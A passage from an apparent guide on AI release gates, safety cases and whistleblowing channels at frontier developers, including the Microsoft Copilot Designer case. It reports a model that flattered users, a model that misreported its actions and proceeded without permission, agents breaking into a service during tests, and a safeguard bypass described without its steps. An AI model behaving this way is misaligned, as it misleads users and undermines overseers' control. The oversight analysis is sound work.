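People forget written rules on busy days, so the pipeline should block any version that lacks a test result or a signature. OpenAI has a similar system for its research. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, and that staff can stop a job within 35 seconds through a central service called Control Room. It also reports that if the service breaks down, frontier research models stop working until it recovers. A small company can copy that feature by treating a missing test result as a failure.

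### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to put pleasing users ahead of accuracy or their interests, for example by agreeing with false claims. To test for it, a team can ask the model each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer that the user seems to believe, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer.

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account.

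OpenAI had made several changes to the model, including a new reinforcement learning signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against the favourable test results, and it decided to launch the model.

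The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other tests.

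The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, and its A/B tests also relied on ratings and preferences. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well on both. OpenAI's other tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The expert testers noticed something, but the launch process did not yet formally treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

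A tester in this position can try to turn her unease into evidence that other people can check. She might write 40 prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and count how often the old and new versions encourage it. This would take a day or two. If the new version encourages the bad idea 18 times and the old one 5, the people deciding on the launch can consider those counts alongside the A/B test results.

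After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. Nearly everything known about the case comes from OpenAI and its staff, who stressed different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that one model designer blamed the instructions the update launched with.

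In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is close to the failure that the grocer's engineers want to catch. Test results about honesty were enough to stop a flagship release, but that doesn't prove the 2025 rules caused the change. OpenAI's chief executive described the decision as normal business, and a model that misleads customers is also a bad product.

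### Data checks and why people undervalue them

A release test may come too late if the fault lies in the data. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa who were building AI for high-stakes fields such as health, lending and conservation. The paper uses the term "data cascade" for a data problem that sets off a series of harmful effects later on. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and about 45% two or more in a single project.

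Many cascades began when a model trained on tidy data was used in the physical world, where dust or a fingerprint on a camera lens, for example, could spoil its predictions. Others began when engineers made decisions about data that required a doctor's or a farmer's knowledge, or when one organisation passed data to another without explaining it. Some cascades took years to appear, by which time the team might have to collect the data again or abandon the project.

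The practitioners knew that data mattered, but they had little reason to spend time on it. Employers and academic conferences gave more credit for a better model than for a cleaner dataset. Clients wanted quick results and were reluctant to pay for data collection. The people who gathered the data, such as health workers, often did it on top of their normal jobs for little or no extra money. AI courses tended to use ready-made datasets, so new engineers had rarely practised finding errors. The study is more useful for explaining how the failures happen than for estimating how common they are across the industry, because the 92% figure comes from interviews with a selected group and relies on a broad definition.

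Successful data checks are also less visible than model improvements. An engineer who improves a model's accuracy by two points can show the gain on a chart, but nobody notices when she removes a fault that would have caused trouble next year. A gate helps because it requires her check before the work can start.

The data engineer whose privacy filter failed could add such a gate in an afternoon. Before training begins, a script compares the number of files that entered the dataset with the number the filter processed. If the totals differ by 12,000, training doesn't start. Other simple checks count missing values, compare each group's share of the data with its share in the last version, and flag any source without a datasheet.

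She can also apply the rule of three to data. She had asked colleagues to inspect a random sample of 500 of the 12,000 unchecked files. If none contained personal details, up to about 0.6% of the 12,000, or 72 files, still could. That might be acceptable for old addresses but not for medical records, where it would be safer to run the filter again on all the files.

### What a small deployer can do

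A company that buys its AI can still require a safety check before it starts using the product. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a free, voluntary starting point that groups the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a clinic with 30 staff wants to buy a chatbot that decides which patients see a doctor first.

| Function | What it covers | What the clinic could do |
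|---|---|---|
| Govern | Rules, roles and responsibility | Keep a list of its AI systems and name the senior nurse as owner of this one |
| Map | The purpose, setting and people affected | Write down who will use the chatbot, who might struggle with it and which uses are off limits |
| Measure | Tests and monitoring | Try the chatbot on 100 past cases that its own doctors have judged |
| Manage | Decisions about the risks | Decide whether to go ahead, who can switch the chatbot off and when to review it |

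The test of 100 cases takes perhaps two days. If the chatbot misses none of 100 urgent cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on its miss rate, which may be too high for a system that acts alone. In that case, the clinic could use it only to make suggestions that a receptionist reviews. Lu and colleagues recommend designing AI components so that people can switch them off or limit them to making suggestions. One of their interviewees described a clinical system in which doctors could send a patient for review even if the model had not flagged her.

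Suppliers can update a model without telling their customers, so old test results may no longer hold. The clinic should ask for a contract term requiring notice of updates, and repeat the test after each one. If the supplier refuses, the clinic can run 20 of the test cases every month as a rough check for changes.

NIST doesn't certify companies, inspect them or tell them how much risk is acceptable, so the clinic has to choose its own threshold. A careless clinic could fill in all four rows and still buy a dangerous product. The framework is mainly useful to an employee because she can point to a government document, instead of her own opinion, when she asks for an owner, a test and an off switch.

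### Who decides at a frontier developer

Frontier developers set out their most important gates in their safety frameworks. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and counted twelve in one edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks generally name the dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a category, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but cannot block a release alone, because OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee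 oversees the decisions. A researcher who believes a model is too dangerous should therefore try to get her evidence to the advisory group before it makes its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, requires staff to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This gives employees specific grounds to reopen a decision. If the justification assumed that a model had no internet access and an engineer finds that it does, she can cite the assumption instead of arguing about risk from the beginning.

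OpenAI's thresholds affected its training in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

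By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these stages but says only that the advisory group "may" review the decisions, so an employee would need to ask which ones it reviews.

### Safety cases for training runs

Aviation and nuclear power companies have long used safety cases, in which the developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. For the grocer's agent, the main claim might be "the agent cannot delete customers' bookings". The smaller claims might be that its login reaches only the practice database, that the login cannot change without approval, and that an alert sounds after any large deletion. A critic can then challenge one of these claims, for example by asking who approves login changes at weekends.

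A safety case always applies to a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly ties it to a given context. If the grocer gave the agent access to payments, a safety case for the practice database would no longer show that the agent was safe.

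On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. The timing is new, since most safety checks are tied to release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests, when the newest models among them were still unreleased.

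The proposal covers how developers train a model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report, describes the steps for approval:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate view of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
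4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security flaw, staff begin a plan to pause every affected run.

A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. The leader responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in performance reviews. This addresses an old complaint from responsible-AI staff that their employers judged people on launches and revenue.

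The written dissent may be the most useful part for an ordinary engineer. In most companies, a person has to volunteer to be the critic and risk her reputation. If someone is assigned to write a dissent for every training run, an engineer can give her evidence to that person. Much depends on who chooses the dissenter and whether the dissenter can annoy the training team without suffering for it.

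Zvi thought the plan would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out fully, but doubted that it would be enough for much more advanced systems. He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the decision wouldn't rest with one level of management. He also objected to relying on lists of known risks, because the dangerous one may not be included. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company.

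OpenAI has since invited outsiders to check some of its reasoning. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

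### When gates become paperwork, or companies rewrite them

Critics of release gates make two main objections. The first is that people learn to satisfy the form's requirements instead of thinking about the risk. The studies give this some support. Lu and colleagues found assessments that teams completed once and forgot, and Nahar and colleagues met data scientists who treated responsible AI as paperwork.

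Once or twice a year, the test owner can check whether the release gate works by submitting a version with a known fault, such as a coding agent instructed to always claim success. If that version gets through, the gate is not working. The owner can also count how often the gate has stopped a release and how often somebody has overridden it. Forty approvals in a row might mean that the team builds carefully or that nobody reads the results, and a planted fault can help show which. If managers override half the failures, either the threshold is wrong or they don't take the gate seriously.

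The second objection is that a company will rewrite its own gate when the gate becomes expensive. The clearest example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy linked each capability level to required safeguards. The policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

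Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on 24 February without that commitment. The news site Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic also said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

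The competitive argument is a serious one. If one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the public may be no safer. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

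But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic could have foreseen pressure from competitors when it made the promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company has largely replaced firm barriers to release with its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. He still preferred an open change to a silent breach or a quiet edit just before a launch.

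For employees at any developer, a voluntary framework is a strong argument only while the company keeps it, so the current version is worth checking before citing it. For example, an engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment could no longer have relied on it in March 2026. She could still have argued that a particular model was unsafe, but only on the merits of that case.

Gates can also weaken when the people who run them leave, even if the rules stay the same. According to Goryachev's website, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and spread the work among senior staff in other groups. That would make it harder for an employee to know whom to ask about the team's tests, though it doesn't show that the tests stopped.

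OpenAI's conduct that autumn is evidence against the most pessimistic view. It added requirements and gave up a release while its main competitor had a stronger model on sale. But it acted after a public failure, and that kind of pressure fades. Laws last longer than a company's resolve, and they weaken the competitive argument against safety checks because rivals face the same rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements based on a model's capabilities.

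A company can make a gate harder to rewrite under pressure by having new thresholds take effect only from the next release. The grocer's head of engineering could still decide that two failures in 300 runs are acceptable, but version 4.2 would need an override with his name on it. If he changes the threshold anyway to get that version through, the record will show the old limit and the date of the change. Staff at a frontier developer can report noncompliance through a formal channel.

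## Formal channels for escalating a concern

An engineer usually turns to her company's formal channel after her manager has refused to act, or when her concern is about the manager. Her report opens a case that somebody has to close, and the company can later check who handled it and how long they took. Many companies set up their channels to catch fraud and harassment, and the people who handle the reports may never have dealt with a concern about an AI model.

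### The parts of a formal channel

| Part | What the company has to decide | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Whether contractors, suppliers and former staff can use the channel | Labellers who work for another firm have no access |
| What it covers | Whether a danger counts when nobody has broken a rule | The channel accepts only violations of law |
| Intake | Where reports arrive, such as a web form, a phone line or a named person | Every route leads to the same executive |
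| Anonymity | Whether a reporter can hide her name and still answer questions | Investigators cannot ask for a missing detail |
| Triage | Who reads a report first and decides how urgent it is | The reader does not understand AI systems |
| Investigation | Who collects the facts, and which records they can open | The investigator works for the person under suspicion |
| Feedback | When the reporter hears back, and how much she learns | She gets an automatic thank-you and then nothing |
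| Appeal | Who looks again if the reporter disputes the outcome | The first decision-maker reviews his own decision |
| Report to the board | What the directors see, and how often | They see only the number of reports |

A labeller who finds medical records in a training file mainly needs access to a formal channel, because she cannot raise the concern through it otherwise. An engineer whose manager listened to her concern but launched anyway depends more on the appeal and the report to the board.

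### How anonymous messages work

A confidential report carries the reporter's name, but only a few people may see it. With an anonymous report, nobody at the company receives the name. Early hotlines took anonymous messages in one direction only, so an investigator who needed one more fact could not ask for it. Two-way systems solve this with a private mailbox for each case:

1. The reporter opens the reporting page on her own phone or computer. An outside firm normally runs the page.
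2. She describes the problem without giving her name. The system issues a case number and a password.
3. The investigator reads the report and leaves a question in the mailbox.
4. The reporter logs in a few days later, reads the question and answers it.
5. They carry on until the investigator closes the case and posts the outcome.

The reporter has to remember to check the mailbox, because the system has no address for her. If she loses the password, she may have to file a new report.

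OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through its Integrity Line. However, an employer may still log the websites that staff visit on work laptops, and a document's properties may include its author's name. OpenAI also treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law protects it, so a reporter who copies a file to her personal phone to attach it could break a rule. It is safer to give the file's title and location and let the investigator open it.

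The content of a report can also identify its author. Suppose 40 people can open a model's release record, eight of them attended the meeting about a skipped test, and one of those eight objected there. A report based on the release record could have come from any of the 40. If it quotes the meeting, only the eight could have written it, and managers will first suspect the one who objected.

A reporter therefore has to balance safety against usefulness. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. One solution is to begin with facts that many colleagues can see and add detail only when the investigator asks for it:

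> We released model 7.2 on 3 June, but its release record has no result for the cyberattack test that our safety framework requires. I don't know whether the result is stored elsewhere or somebody approved an exception. Please check with the evaluation team and tell me here what you find. If nobody ran the test, please ask the person responsible for the release whether the model should stay available.

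An engineer who has already argued with her manager about a safety concern gains little from reporting it anonymously, because he will guess that the report is hers. She may do better to report under her own name and ask for confidentiality. A named report is also evidence that the company knew she had raised the concern, which can matter if she later complains of retaliation.

### OpenAI's process

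OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026 covers both misconduct and AI safety concerns, but handles them differently. Staff can take misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024 and runs around the clock, according to an announcement by OpenAI (2026). The investigation then follows these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
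2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. It may also tell the board's Audit Committee about a serious allegation.
3. An investigator collects documents and interviews people.
4. The investigator or the relevant team tries to determine whether anybody broke a law or policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
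6. OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the report, except in extenuating circumstances, and tells her when it has resolved the matter.
7. After some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, it may contact her 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has punished her.

For a report made on Monday 1 June, the acknowledgement would be due by Wednesday 3 June and the update by 1 July.

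OpenAI expects staff to discuss safety concerns in ordinary research, product and launch meetings first, because judging them takes a lot of technical context. Staff can escalate to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Escalating leads to a review of how the company is making the decision, not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review has ended. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for the review, so an engineer worried about a launch in ten days should put the launch date in the first line of her report.

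### Anthropic's process

Anthropic's published policy covers a narrower subject, suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company first published the reporting policy in December 2025. In March 2026 it posted a revision, which staff had received in February, with more reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries. Its change log lists no later revision up to the end of May. The Responsible Scaling Policy itself changed three times between the March posting and the end of May, so anyone reporting noncompliance should name the version that applied on the day in question.

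An employee who isn't sure whether something breaks the framework can discuss it informally, but that conversation does not count as a report. Formal reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the framework. The board receives quarterly updates.

Raising a concern informally suits an engineer who may have misread a requirement. But she may leave the conversation believing she has reported the problem, while the other person thinks she only asked a question. She can prevent this by asking, "Are you treating this as a report, or do I need to file one?"

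The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, described the original version of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside provider. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the policy and to use internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first for a frontier developer. AIWI could not tell exactly which research partners and outside workers the policy covered, or which law supported Anthropic's statement that reporting noncompliance internally is legally protected.

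| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Informal step | Normal discussion at work | An inquiry that does not count as a report |
| Default recipient | Compliance, for safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anonymous two-way messages | Yes | Yes |
| First reply | Two business days for misconduct, no deadline for safety concerns | No published deadline |
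| Later updates | 30 days for misconduct, notice at the end of a safety review | No published deadline |
| Appeal | None described | None described |
| Board | May receive serious cases | Receives quarterly updates |

### Three cases under both policies

#### A skipped test

If an evaluator at Anthropic found that the company had released a model without a cyberattack test that its safety framework requires, she could use the reporting policy, which is meant for such cases. Her report would go to the officer responsible for the framework, who should be able to find out quickly whether the test exists but may also have been involved in the release. The quarterly updates provide a check on him, but a report that arrives just after one update could wait almost three months for the next, and many people may have used the model by then.

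At OpenAI, the evaluator would have no deadline to rely on if Compliance treated the missing test only as a safety concern. If someone left the test out deliberately, that could also be misconduct, and misconduct reports have deadlines and an investigator. She can therefore write, "I don't know whether this was deliberate, so please consider it under both parts of the policy."

#### A lawful but reckless plan

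The plan to release the voice-copying tool breaks no law or company rule. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include features that could enable fraud, so the policy would cover the engineer's report. But Compliance may find that the right people have already made the decision. She would have a better chance if she showed that they lacked a relevant fact than if she only repeated her disagreement. For instance, she could point out that she copied a colleague's voice from a public video after the director approved the launch.

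At Anthropic, the same plan would fall outside the published policy unless it broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has other routes, and it said in a late 2025 Future of Life Institute survey that its whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns that may violate no specific rule. It has not published its policies for matters outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders cannot compare how the two companies would treat her.

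#### A concern about the recipient

A researcher may think that the person who receives safety reports has been ignoring them. In Anthropic's December 2025 version, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer went directly to the company's president. Naming an alternative is better than leaving the reporter to find one, but a director with no management job would be more independent than the president, who is a senior executive.

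At OpenAI, staff could report alleged misconduct by the head of Compliance to Legal, HR or the security investigators. A safety concern is harder to send elsewhere, because Compliance also manages the Integrity Line. A researcher could raise it with a member of the Safety Advisory Group in the course of ordinary work, but the policy describes no separate formal route. Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

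### What other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scored each company's reporting policy on 29 criteria, such as whether former staff can report and whether the company sets itself a deadline to reply. The criteria come partly from international standards and EU law. Each is worth up to 10 points, and a company gets zero on any criterion for which the institute finds no information. The previous scores come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

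| Company | What an outsider can read | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on reporting noncompliance | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full Raising Concerns Policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy and a link to its hotline | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that staff may report imminent threats to government agencies | 1.0 | 1.0 |
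| Mistral | A statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | Not rated | 0.5 |

Alibaba Cloud scored 0.5 on the strength of a code of ethics, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only the people it covers can read. Meta told the institute that it was also preparing a process for reporting catastrophic risk or noncompliance with its safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would go to the company's governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Two of those recipients seem close to the decisions that staff might want to report, so a separate route to the board would be useful.

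The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, and credits such companies with publishing annual statistics. Microsoft was not among the nine companies.

People who don't work for an AI developer can sometimes report problems to it too. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists a form for security flaws, a programme that rewards people who find them, and an address where users can report safety issues. An engineer whose company has built a product on an Anthropic model could use that address if the model behaved dangerously, although she should also tell her employer.

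### What outside reviewers found

AIWI started the Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. Its *AI Companies* page sorts companies into three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses only that it has a policy. At Level 1, outsiders can read the policy. At Level 2, they can also see evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, the outcomes and how many of the people who made reports later left. No AI company on the list had reached Level 2. By comparison, 54% of 70 companies in the Netherlands published statistics about their cases, according to a 2024 study that AIWI cites.

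In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns, after a public row over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations. AIWI reviewed the three-page policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the 13-page replacement at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so the changes cannot all be credited to AIWI.

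The three critical improvements were a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for replying. The deadlines help safety less than they appear to, because OpenAI lists them under misconduct.

AIWI also identified several gaps:

- The policy describes no appeal, and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disputes an outcome.
- It does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior executives.
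- Only the appendix for the European Union requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares her identity more widely.
- OpenAI does not commit to publishing, or giving its staff, any measure of how well the channel works.
- It does not commit to some of the duties in California's law on frontier AI, such as monthly updates to the reporter.

AIWI called its assessment preliminary and based it on the text alone. OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down, but that would help someone reporting a concern only after they had decided to trust the channel.

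The two reviewers sometimes disagree about the same policy. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, while AIWI could find no such process. The institute gave Anthropic zero on that point, although Anthropic's December policy had sent complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the president. It also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way messages, although OpenAI's policy offers them. Correcting that score would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google's, so the order of the top three means very little.

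None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring how well its channel works or for having an outsider certify it. Only Google earned any credit for an appeal process. None of the companies monitored for retaliation for a full year after a case closed, the period the institute considers adequate.

Some of the evidence behind the scores comes from the companies themselves. In the late-2025 survey, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the statement that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Those answers may be true, but employees outside the function can't verify them.

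### Do hotlines work?

In the largest study of internal reporting, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary of their 2020 findings, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. A high number of reports therefore does not by itself mean that a company is badly run.

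Well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the study does not prove that hotlines prevented fines. Fines and lawsuits measure legal trouble, so they would miss much of the harm from an AI product that the law allows. The findings support having a channel that people use, but they can't show that a frontier developer's channel would stop a dangerous release.

AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third had uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. EQS has an interest in that result, and a company can count only the losses it has discovered.

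Reporting a concern inside a company can be risky. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented involved people who had first reported internally. This is not the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had also reported internally first, so most victims would probably be internal reporters even if internal and external reporting were equally risky. Internal reporting may still carry more risk, since an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern.

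For AI companies, the available evidence is about trust. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many did not know about or understand their company's channel. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would make their working lives harder. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on whistleblowing. AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to it. Still, a company can cheaply keep the training from singling people out by giving it to everyone.

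No frontier developer has published figures on how often staff use its channel. Anthropic informally gave METR some information about usage during a review of its safety framework, but AIWI reports no numbers. Like a count of incidents, a published total would be hard to interpret alone, so an anonymous staff survey would also help. The Future of Life Institute suggests that good practice would mean at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

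### A minimum channel for a company without one

ISO 37002, an international standard published in 2021, can help a company that has no channel for raising concerns. It gives guidance on whistleblowing systems of any size, based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection. It divides the work into four steps, which are receiving reports, assessing them, addressing them and closing the case. A company cannot be certified against the standard in the usual way, because it contains recommendations rather than requirements.

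ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, and companies can seek certification against it. One of its controls calls for a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, access for contractors, qualified staff with the power to investigate, timely escalation to management, and protection from reprisals. A company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission, so an employee can ask whether her company's certificate covers this one.

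Suppose a software company with 45 staff adapts a supplier's model for its customers. It could build a basic channel along the lines of ISO 37002 as follows:

1. The owner appoints two recipients, such as the finance director and a board member who does not work at the company. A reporter can choose either, and neither handles a complaint about himself.
2. A one-page policy covers staff, contractors and former staff. It accepts any good-faith concern that an AI system could harm people, even if nobody has broken a rule.
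3. Reporters can use email, a meeting or an anonymous mailbox run by an outside provider.
4. The recipient replies within seven days and asks whether anyone is in immediate danger. If so, he contacts the person who can switch the system off that day.
5. Someone from outside the team concerned collects the facts. If nobody else understands the model, the company pays an independent engineer for a day or two.
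6. The reporter learns the result, or at least the progress, within three months. If a launch is closer than that, she gets an answer before the launch.
7. If she disagrees, the other recipient reviews the decision.
8. The recipient asks her after one, six and twelve months whether anyone has treated her worse.
9. The board receives a summary every quarter, and any report about a danger to life at once.

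The seven-day and three-month limits match those in the institute's index. European Union law generally requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel, so this company would have to check its duties if it hired five more people.

Anonymity is the hardest part for a small company to provide. If only two engineers work on the model, a technical report will point to one of them, whatever system it came through. The company should state this limit in its policy so that nobody relies on a protection it can't provide. The recipient can reduce the risk of identifying the reporter by checking every recent release instead of only the one in the report, which makes the inquiry look routine.

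The company should test the channel before anyone needs it. The outside board member can submit an invented report on a Friday afternoon, marked so that the other recipient knows it is a test, and ask one question through the mailbox. If no answer arrives within seven days, that step needs repair.

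## What happened to individuals who raised concerns

A good reporting policy does not guarantee that a company will treat people well when they use it. Four cases at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have enough public detail to compare. Three of the four people left their companies, and each disagrees with their former employer about why.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft tool that made images from written requests, using OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not work on the tool but tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He first found a technique that he said got past some of the safeguards against harmful images. He then concluded that the problem was wider, because harmless requests could also produce harmful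 images. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a set of letters to Microsoft's board and public officials, Jones gives the example of the request "car accident", which once produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car.

The letters and reporting by GeekWire give this order of events:

| Date | What Jones did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Reported the technique to his managers and, on their instructions, to an internal security system | Staff closed the case that day because it did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, and suggested that he contact OpenAI |
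| 9 December | Sent the details to OpenAI through its website | He says he got no reply |
| 14 December | Published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3, and told his managers about it | His manager said Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it. He did, and says the department never explained why |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to three members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | Microsoft and OpenAI said his technique did not bypass their safety systems |
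| 14 February | Asked Microsoft, in an internal post with more than 70,000 views, to withdraw the tool temporarily | The tool stayed available |
| 6 March | Wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers | Within two days, Microsoft had blocked some of the requests he had complained about |

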